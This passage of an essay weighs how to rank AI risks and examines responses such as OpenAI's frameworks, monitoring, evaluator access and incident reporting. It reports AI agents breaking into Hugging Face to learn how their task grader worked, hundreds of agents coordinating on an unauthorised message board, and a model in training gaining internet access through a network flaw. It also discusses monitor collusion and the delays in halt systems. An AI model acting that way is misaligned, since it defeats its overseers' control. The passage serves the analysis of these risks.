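The paper groups the dangers into three: AI capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt, powerful systems could permanently escape human control, and a company or state could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage. The first group includes labour market upheaval and pandemics that AI makes easier to cause, so the paper treats speed as a cause of several harms at once rather than simply putting malfunction first.

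Its contributors also call the explosion uncertain. InfoCom reports that limits on computer hardware, the difficulty of automating every part of research, or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a mathematical reason for caution, which is that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time between one generation of AI and the next rapidly approaches zero.

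For example, suppose each generation of AI improves on the last by the same factor, and the first takes six months. If every later generation takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 12 however many generations there are. If the nth generation instead takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5, …), ten generations take about 18 months and the total has no limit. Growth is then faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If no generation can take less than a month, perhaps because training needs that long, growth eventually becomes exponential.

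This objection still leaves room for rapid progress. With a one-month minimum, companies could complete twelve generations in a year. If two generations a year had been normal, they would make six years of progress in one, which may be fast enough to overwhelm regulators.

Barak gives a better reason to doubt the argument. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure stays related to the task. The model may follow its instructions literally but miss their purpose, or break an obvious rule to get the task done. It usually does not pretend to work on one task while pursuing an unrelated goal of its own.

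The distinction determines whether people can use AI to monitor AI. If misalignment is bounded, a monitor with its own instructions has no reason to collude with the model it watches, and developers can use monitors at least as strong as that model. Three monitors that each miss 20% of violations would together miss only 0.8% if their mistakes were independent, but adding monitors would not help if they colluded.

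The attack on Hugging Face fits Barak's description better than Amodei's account suggests. Amodei is right that the targets were unrelated to the task, but the agents attacked them mainly to learn how the task's grader worked. The evidence on conspiracy is less comforting, because hundreds of agents cooperated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. However, they all had the same kind of task, while Barak's point is about a monitor with a different task. The incident therefore does not refute his main claim, but it shows that agents with a shared aim can help one another break the rules.

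Barak accepts that even bounded misalignment could have extremely harmful results in high-stakes work, including AI research, and that scheming may emerge in more capable models. As AI helps to build its successors, he expects misalignment to grow or shrink rather than stay exactly level. A 10% fall per generation would leave about 35% of it after ten generations, while a 10% rise would multiply it by 2.6. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, mainly through investment and careful execution. Amodei also believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, so the two disagree more about whether people will have time to solve the problem than about whether they can.

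### Social and economic harm first

Lazar and colleagues also argue that harms already under way should take priority over rogue AI, which most signatories probably thought was some way off. They say that AI is sure to worsen inequality, and that governments and companies can use it to undermine people's freedom. They add that if a society is unwilling to deal with present harms, there is no reason to be confident that it will deal with future ones.

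Another premise of the case is that better engineering would leave many of these harms in place. A publisher could still replace its junior writers with a model that never made a mistake and refused to help any criminal. Making the model more reliable may even speed up the replacement.

One reply is that the losses come slowly and people can partly reverse them. Barak thinks a "permanent underclass", cut off from work and wealth, could not last in a democracy, because a government would have to respond if most of its voters were suffering. He also argues that any AI powerful enough to cause such disruption would bring rapid growth, and so more money for a safety net.

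Andreessen goes further and denies that the harm will occur. He says fear of mass unemployment rests on the "lump of labour fallacy", the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. When machines make goods cheaper, he argues, people have money left to buy other things, and producing those things requires workers. He also expects competition to spread the gains, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everyone.

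His argument concerns the total number of jobs, so it doesn't show that the writer who loses a job will find another at the same pay. In the payroll records discussed earlier, overall employment rose while young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell. The weakness in Barak's reply is its assumption that voters will keep their power, and he worries himself that they may not. Legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive, and AI systems that replaced officials would not leak, resign or blow the whistle if a government told them to pursue its opponents. If economic power turned into political power in this way, the loss would no longer be easy to reverse.

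The argument from urgency also has a gap. A harm that arrives later may still require earlier action:

Latest year to start = year the harm arrives − years needed to prepare

If a harm will arrive in 2032 and a defence takes six years to build, work on the defence has to start in 2026, as does work on harms that people can already see. Hinton, Bengio and the others similarly warn that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins.

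### Panic first

Andreessen argues that fear of AI does more damage than AI will. He says that important new technologies, from electric light to the internet, have set off moral panics, and that people with something to gain exploit these panics. He calls the sincere reformers "Baptists" and those who profit from new restrictions "bootleggers", after the two groups that benefited from the American ban on alcohol. In his account, the bootleggers usually win, and large companies end up with rules that keep competitors out. He says the public then loses the benefits of AI, and the West may lose its lead to China, the outcome he considers the greatest risk.

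By Andreessen's own test, his interests matter too, because his firm invests in AI companies. He also admits that a panic may inflate a legitimate concern, so the history of panics can't show that this one is baseless. In 2023 he asked those who warned of rogue AI what testable hypothesis they had. The break-ins of 2026 partly answer that question. He had dismissed the danger because AI is not alive and has no goals, but the agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they had goals in his sense.

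Critics of panic often cite Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work made extinction by AI a serious topic. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* announced that he had done "an about-face". He was more moderate in the 2023 interview with UnHerd. He had started "slightly worrying" that a surge of negative talk could lead to a permanent ban, a "permafrost" in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. He thought this was unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier, and he still wanted more concern about AI than there was.

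Bostrom feared a ban because AI might help humanity survive other dangers. Suppose advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI each carry a 10% risk of extinction. If they arrive in that order, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If AI comes first and then removes the other two dangers, the risk is 10%. The conclusion depends on AI removing those dangers, and Bostrom added that people need time to prepare for AI.

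In a later interview, published by watson as *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*, he was asked where action was most urgent. He began with alignment and went on to people who use AI to harm others, so he didn't put panic first there either.

Amodei shares some of the critics' dislike of alarm but accepts that the danger is real. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complains that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using quasi-religious language and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He writes that this made a backlash inevitable. On this view, panic matters partly because it discredits warnings people may need later.

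Putting panic first assumes that the other harms are small, as does the label "panic" itself. Some opposition to AI also has little to do with extinction. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), says the past 20 years of technology have made many Americans doubt that they will be among the winners. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026) similarly attributes public anger to the feeling that an elite will keep the gains. If these accounts are right, reassuring people about extinction will do little to calm them, and reducing economic harm may be one of the better ways to prevent panic.

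### Whether one risk distracts from another

Some writers object to warnings of extinction, even ones that might be true, because they think these take attention away from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead advertise future dangers so that documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He notes that some of them called for a halt to new language models in March 2023, but none of them then observed it. In September that year Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction, and within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

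Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also says the industry itself has imposed the extinction story. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that the industry's "prophets" present themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe. Andreessen's complaint about bootleggers is much the same, although he wants fewer rules and Kayser-Bril wants stronger ones.

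The sequence of events Kayser-Bril describes doesn't establish that the warnings weakened the Act, since companies also lobbied openly against it because of its cost. He doubts that executives planned the strategy together. The Zurich experiments found no such distraction among individual readers, but they didn't test legislators.

Present harms can also get more of legislators' attention even as their share of it falls. Suppose a parliament holds ten hearings a year on AI, eight of them on discrimination and fraud. After a wave of extinction warnings, it holds 30, ten of them on those harms. Their share has fallen from 80% to 33%, but the number of hearings on them has risen from eight to ten. To show that the warnings distracted legislators, a researcher would have to find that hearings, staff or money for present harms fell below what they would have been without the warnings.

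A company's motives for warning about a danger are also weak evidence of how large the danger is. A locksmith who warns of burglars wants to sell locks, but may still be right. Bostrom told UnHerd that the feuds between people with different concerns are "completely unnecessary". That is true when research on those concerns can proceed side by side, but less true when funders have to choose between them.

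### No single harm first

Arvind Narayanan, one of the three who warned of the rogue human, later developed a broader position with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. Because people and organisations change slowly, they expect even a very capable system to take decades to transform society. They therefore conclude that governments should favour resilience, meaning measures that limit damage from many kinds of failure, over drastic steps against one imagined catastrophe.

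The argument works best for hospitals, courts and factories, which are slow to adopt new systems. It works less well for AI companies, which can use a new model internally on the day they finish it. According to InfoCom, Anthropic says its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only general supervision, up from 1% in March. The company measured this itself, and completing tasks under supervision is far from running a laboratory without people. But slow adoption by hospitals would not slow this kind of growth.

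Barak reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that change will be slow. He guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be through a "hot mess" of problems, none of which would have been catastrophic alone. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies keep it for their richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in a moderate-sized attack, and an alarmed government restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Labour disruption, malicious use, panic and chilling all contribute to the war.

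If harms combine in this way, ranking them may matter less than reducing any of them. Suppose there are five independent problems, each with a 30% chance of becoming serious, and disaster follows if at least three do. The chance of disaster is about 16%. Cutting one problem's chance from 30% to 10% lowers it to about 11%, and so does cutting all five from 30% to 26%. Which problem gets the larger cut doesn't matter if all five start out equally likely and are equally hard to reduce.

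Real problems are unlikely to be so evenly matched, and a government that accepts Barak's view still has to decide which ones to spend money on first. His scenario is also hard to refute, because almost any disaster has several causes and could be called a hot mess afterwards.

### What could change people's minds by the end of 2028

Each position depends on a premise that events could weaken within about two years. The observations below would count against a position without refuting it.

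| What comes first | Premise it depends on | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious people | People with AI do great harm before AI does so unprompted | The costliest AI incident so far is a malfunction that nobody directed |
| Malfunction | Control does not improve as fast as capabilities | Outside evaluators find that each new generation breaks its limits less often in the same long tests with many agents |
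| Social and economic harm | The losses last unless governments act | Young people's employment in exposed jobs returns to its level of November 2022 while firms use more AI and governments do little |
| Panic | The other harms are small beside the lost benefits | A malfunction or an AI-executed attack passes the $1.4 billion threshold |
| No single harm | The harms are of similar size or act together | One kind of harm does most of the damage, with little contribution from the rest |

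Amodei's botnet prediction could be tested sooner, since the 6 to 12 months he gave end between March and September 2027. But he wrote that a swarm could be capable of such an attack, not that one would happen, so a year without an attack would prove little. To test the prediction, evaluators would need to have a swarm attempt the attack in a sealed copy of a large network.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a forecast that is easier to test. He puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. If a reader starts by giving equal weight to Clark's 60% and a sceptic's 10%, and it happens, the weight on Clark's view should rise to 60 ÷ (60 + 10), or 86%. If it doesn't happen, the weight should fall to 40 ÷ (40 + 90), or 31%. The reader would learn more if it happens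 than if it doesn't, because Clark himself allows a considerable chance that it won't.

### Facts and values

Most of these disputes are about facts. Researchers can measure whether misalignment shrinks in stronger models, whether displaced workers recover their pay, and whether warnings about extinction take money from other problems. Barak and Amodei could both change their minds after a few more generations of models without changing their values.

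Other disputes would remain even if everyone had perfect information, because the answer can depend on whose interests count, as Bostrom's recent work shows. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) describes a paper in which he considers only people alive today, all of whom will otherwise die of age or disease. He calculates that if an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) raised life expectancy to about 1,400 years, developing it could lengthen their lives on average even with a 97% risk of extinction. The paper is about the best time to build superintelligence, and he doesn't recommend building it at once.

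A simplified version of the calculation shows where the 97% comes from and what happens if future people count as well:

Highest acceptable risk = 1 − (40 + F) ÷ (1,400 + F)

Here 40 is the number of years a typical person has left without superintelligence. F is the value of all future generations, in years of life for each person alive today, assuming they will exist unless AI causes extinction. If F is zero, the highest acceptable risk is 97%. If F is 10,000, it is 12%, and if F is 100,000, it is about 1%. Two people could therefore agree on every prediction about AI and still disagree about whether a 20% risk of extinction is worth taking. Steven Levy, who interviewed Bostrom for Wired, objected that after an extinction nobody else is born, as Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* reports.

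Power and consent raise similar questions. Barak would reject a future ruled by a few unelected people, even if everyone were rich. Lazar and colleagues ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants highly advanced AI. Someone who cares only about deaths and money would give neither concern any weight, and no measurement could prove that person wrong.

People also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Andreessen wants evidence of danger before he accepts a restriction, while Lazar and colleagues accept some precautions against harms that have not yet appeared. The choice is partly a matter of values, because it decides whether the public suffers from a missed danger or from a false alarm.

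## How the order changes what gets done

When a government acts on a ranking of AI risks, the risk it puts first affects who has to respond. A government that puts malfunction first will press AI companies to test and contain their systems. If it puts labour disruption first, it will rely mostly on its own tax and benefit offices.

### Matching measures to harms

| Harm | Main measures | Who has to act | What the measures miss |
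|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Testing, containment, monitoring and a reliable way to stop a system | AI developers and outside evaluators | Failures in conditions nobody tested |
| Incorrect use | Products that ask for missing facts and check their own sources, and training for users | Developers, employers and professional bodies | Mistakes that neither the product nor the user notices |
| AI-assisted attack | Limits on what models will answer, and checks on supplies such as synthetic DNA | Developers, suppliers and governments | Attackers who use models without safeguards |
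| AI-executed attack | Detecting and banning abusive accounts, and faster software repairs | Developers, software makers and likely targets | Small organisations that install repairs late |
| Labour disruption | Income support and retraining | Governments and employers | People who were never hired |
| Panic | Prompt and accurate public information | Companies, public authorities and the press | Anger about jobs or power, which facts about safety don't address |
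| Chilling | Narrow restrictions, clear liability rules and trials that compare a tool with the alternative | Legislators, regulators and buyers | Tools that nobody offers for a trial |

These measures act at different points on the way to harm. Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain in which someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Developers and governments can intervene early by changing what models can do or who gets them. Bernardi and colleagues call later interventions societal adaptation, which means reducing the damage from AI capabilities that have already spread.

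Adaptation can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Suppose a criminal wants to use a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make the staff's contact details harder to find, train them to recognise such emails, and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful.

Someone who ranks extinction first will prefer to act early in the chain of events that could lead to it, because nobody could remedy it afterwards. Much more can be done after people lose their jobs. Bernardi and colleagues point out that compensation could even exceed a worker's former pay.

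If 100,000 workers each lose $10,000 a year, replacing half of that income costs $500 million a year. But income support fits the current kind of disruption badly. Unemployment benefit usually depends on having worked, and the best evidence so far of an effect on jobs is that firms hire fewer young people, so a graduate who never got a first job may receive nothing. A subsidy for first jobs would reach more of these graduates, though it would also pay firms for people they would have hired anyway.

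### Priorities built into institutions

Some organisations have already written a ranking into their rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company measures before it releases a model. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement most closely. The company adds an ability to this list only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

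Much of the order follows from the criteria. Gradual job losses would probably fail the last criterion, because they build up slowly and governments can compensate people. Fraud falls short on severity, because AI-related losses would take more than 200 years to reach $200 billion at the rate reported to the FBI in 2025.

A company has a practical reason to insist that risks be measurable, since it cannot set a threshold for something it cannot test. But this can lead it to prioritize a risk that has good tests over a larger one that doesn't. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas.

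The attack on Hugging Face involved "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without a person directing it. OpenAI had placed this ability on a lower tier, as a subject for research. A high rating in any of the three main areas did trigger a report on safeguards against misalignment, but OpenAI had set no threshold for long-range autonomy itself.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out four systemic risks, which are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI covers the same four in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about complying with the law. It had earlier left manipulation out of its own Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting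 political campaigning and investigating misuse. Neither of OpenAI's two lists includes job disruption.

Google DeepMind made a similar choice in April 2025, when its researchers divided the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrated on the first two. They expected ordinary safety engineering to deal with many mistakes, and thought that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone.

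Two months earlier, the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It directed the institute towards risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and away from bias and freedom of speech. The institute's work changed less than the new name suggests, because it has since studied persuasion and agents that exceed their instructions.

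An organisation may leave a harm off its list only because it can do little about it. Google DeepMind, for example, cannot run an unemployment scheme. If every organisation reasons this way about the same harm, it may go unaddressed.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's own ranking came under pressure within weeks of the attack. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. The company's 2025 framework did not specify adequate safeguards for a critical model, and it required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company had specified them. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to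 Astra* rated the model critical and described stronger safeguards for its release.

The new rules may be better than the old ones, which did not specify the safeguards for such a model. But a company that writes its own limits can change them when they become a burden.

OpenAI paused some training after the July attack, then stopped work on its most capable models again in September. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on a later OpenAI post, says that on 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and gained limited internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days, which was long enough to repair a network but much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants for alignment research.

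The more lasting changes concern containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes isolated environments, monitoring and other safeguards from training to release. ITHome reports that OpenAI no longer connects the training environments of its most advanced models to the live internet. The company also requires "safety cases", structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough, and accepts that these will slow releases.

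*OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report from The Insider, describes how OpenAI now stops a model. Before the model produces an answer, the software that runs it requests permission from a central service called Control Room, which denies the request if someone has halted the task. The software stores earlier permissions for a short time, so a halt can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. In that time, 700 agents each taking one action a second could still take 24,500 actions.

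In July, though, the slow part was deciding to stop, so a faster switch alone would have changed little. A more useful feature is another AI model that monitors the training and can trigger a halt itself. OpenAI says this monitor caught the September incident.

Control Room also blocks every request if it breaks down or an attacker disables it. That is sensible in a laboratory, where a lost day of research hurts few people. If a hospital's diagnostic tool used the same design, a technical fault would disrupt patients' care.

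Monitoring also adds to the computing power a company needs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the increase at about 20%, so work that needed 1,000 chips would need about 1,200. That gives a company in a close race a reason to cut back on monitoring.

Outsiders now have more access, but how much more is disputed. Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the evaluation.

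thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people there for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This last omission matters because, in the Hugging Face case, the company had missed or failed to act on warnings. Apollo does have some protection for its independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

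Governments have used both agreements and lawsuits. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. California sued the company in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He uses the term much more broadly than Bengio and colleagues.

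All of these measures put malfunction and cyberattacks first. They would do nothing for a graduate who cannot find a first job.

### Control against distribution

A measure against one harm can make another worse. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October OpenAI revised its guidelines so that models should work out what people intend instead of following instructions literally. OpenAI admits that its current models do not fully do this. An agent that had understood the intention behind "solve the test" would have left Hugging Face alone. But an agent that understands a criminal's intention is more useful to the criminal, so under the guidelines models should also minimise harm.

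Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, describes a wider conflict between control and distribution. People who fear attackers or runaway systems tend to want control, such as reserving the strongest models for governments and trusted companies, or restricting models that anyone can download. People who fear that a few will gain too much power tend to want distribution, with wide access to AI and more openness about how governments and laboratories use it.

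Barak thinks neither extreme would end well, and he wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. He also worries that if only the executive and a few companies had the best models, legislators, courts and journalists would have to oversee them with weaker tools. He writes in a personal capacity, but he works for a company that earns money from wide access.

Some governments may want to reserve powerful models for national security and for building better AI. Barak replies that these are the riskiest uses, and that failures in closed settings can go unnoticed. The 2026 incidents partly support him. Most of the known break-ins occurred while companies were training or testing models, when limits on public release would not have helped. But the GTG-1002 espionage group used a product that Anthropic sold to the public, and tighter control of accounts might have stopped it sooner.

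In cybersecurity, restricting a model hinders the people who repair software as well as those who attack it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* argues that advanced cyber capabilities are unlikely to stay within a few American laboratories for long and calls for giving trusted defenders wider access to AI tools. If so, whether a restriction helps depends on what defenders do before those capabilities spread.

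Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and criminals will have an equally good model in ten months. If software makers get the model now and repair 80 flaws a month, 200 will remain when the criminals catch up. If only the model's developer can use it, and the developer repairs 20 flaws a month, 800 will remain. Criminals wait ten months under either policy, but sharing the model with software makers leaves a quarter as many flaws to exploit.

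Somebody still has to decide who counts as trusted. Large software firms are easy to approve, while a small hospital may not know it should apply. Hugging Face had a related problem in July, when the safeguards on commercial models hindered its defence.

Privacy creates another conflict. Some customers want AI companies to delete their data at once, which protects them from surveillance but also hides anyone building a weapon. Barak suggests letting only AI monitors read the data, with strict rules on what they may report and how long companies can keep the data. That would stop curious employees from reading it, though people would have to trust whoever writes the rules.

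The effects of pausing AI development depend on what stops. If companies stop training new models but keep selling the old ones, Barak expects they may compete even harder for customers. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from new rivals. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing it because developers can make training look like ordinary use, and very intrusive inspections would also concentrate power. Barak still wants research on how to verify a pause, and thinks the strongest reason for one is to let alignment research catch up. He is less sure that society would use the time, since governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change.

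### Disclosing incidents

Publishing a report of an incident warns other possible victims and helps other developers avoid the same mistake. It can also alarm people who have no way to judge how serious the incident was. A company may fear that a prosecutor will use the report against it, and California's lawsuit gives some reason for that fear.

Confidential reporting, which US aviation already uses, is a partial answer. Bommasani and colleagues describe a system, run by NASA, that collects reports of aviation safety problems. They suggest that AI companies could report details to the agencies that need them, and those agencies could then share anonymised findings with the rest of the industry. This would limit both embarrassment and alarm.

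Too much secrecy can cause more alarm later. Cruise, for example, lost its permit partly because of what it had told regulators. People who learn that a company hid one accident may reasonably suspect it hid others. A short early notice of what happened, who is at risk and what remains unknown gives them less reason to guess. If an attack is still under way, the company may have to withhold technical details until defenders have fixed the vulnerability.

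### Why first place should not take the whole budget

Even if everyone agreed on the order, it would usually be wrong to spend everything on the worst harm. Suppose one harm has a size of 100 and another 60, and each unit of effort removes 20% of what remains of the harm it targets. The first three units remove more if they go to the larger harm, but a fourth would remove only about 10 there, compared with 12 from the smaller one.

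| Unit of effort spent on a harm | Removed from the larger harm | Removed from the smaller harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 12 |
| Second | 16 | 9.6 |
| Third | 12.8 | 7.68 |
| Fourth | 10.24 | 6.14 |

The first three units should go to the larger harm. A fourth unit would remove 10.24 from the larger harm but 12 from the smaller one, which nobody has worked on yet. With ten units, the best split is six for the larger harm and four for the smaller one. That removes about 109 in total, compared with 89 if all ten go to the larger harm.

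The result depends on how tractable each harm is. If each unit removed only 5% of what remained of the larger harm, the first unit would remove just 5, and the first four units should go to the smaller harm, even though it ranks second by size. On the original figures, someone with only four units should use them all on the larger harm if the smaller one is below 51.2.

Some measures don't have diminishing returns. A shutdown system that covers half of a company's computers may achieve little if agents can move to the other half, so the company should either complete it or spend the money elsewhere. Different organizations also control different budgets. If OpenAI spent less on monitors, the savings would not go to unemployment benefits. The calculation is most useful to someone who can divide money among measures against different harms, such as a legislature or a research funder.

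### Measures that help under most orders

People who cannot agree on a ranking can look for measures that would be worthwhile under several rankings. Barak names technical safety research, stronger defences and a wider spread of AI's economic benefits. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation, and Just Security calls for a central US system for reporting AI incidents.

Incident reporting helps with fewer harms than this suggests. It suits malfunctions and attacks that the victim notices. Bommasani and colleagues argue that it can reveal harms nobody was looking for, and that it burdens companies only when something goes wrong. But they also warn that incidents go unreported even where the law requires reports, as with reactions to vaccines. They advise starting with a narrow set of events so that reports don't overwhelm agencies. That set would probably leave out most small mistakes by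 ordinary users.

Measuring labour disruption requires payroll and hiring data, because a firm's decision not to fill a job produces no incident to report. Reporting could either reduce or increase panic. It could even worsen chilling, since a register of failures leaves out the patients whom a tool helped. Reporting how much people use each system, as well as how often it fails, would reduce that bias. So the claim holds clearly for malfunction and malicious use, weakly for incorrect use, and hardly at all for labour disruption, panic and chilling.

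Administration costs money too. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports in the US will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. A smaller register for AI should cost less, but it would still need people to read and investigate the reports.

Societal adaptation covers more of the list because it includes so many measures. Backup power protects a hospital whether a criminal, a faulty agent or a storm cuts the supply. Income support helps displaced workers regardless of why their jobs disappeared, and better defences can make it safer to release useful tools. Adaptation has serious limits, though. It can be slow, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that societies took decades to act against smoking. It also can't help after an extinction, so someone who thinks that outcome likely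 would still want to change the AI systems themselves.

A general measure can reduce each harm by less than a specialised one would and still be the better choice when nobody is sure which harm is largest. Suppose there are six harms, one with a size of 100 and five with a size of 40. A general measure removes 5% of all six, or 15 in total. A specialised measure removes 20% of a single harm, which is 20 if the funder picks the large one and 8 otherwise. The specialised measure is better on average only if the funder has more than a 58% chance of picking correctly. In the Delphi study, the estimates for the leading risks overlapped so much that few people could claim to be that confident about which is largest.
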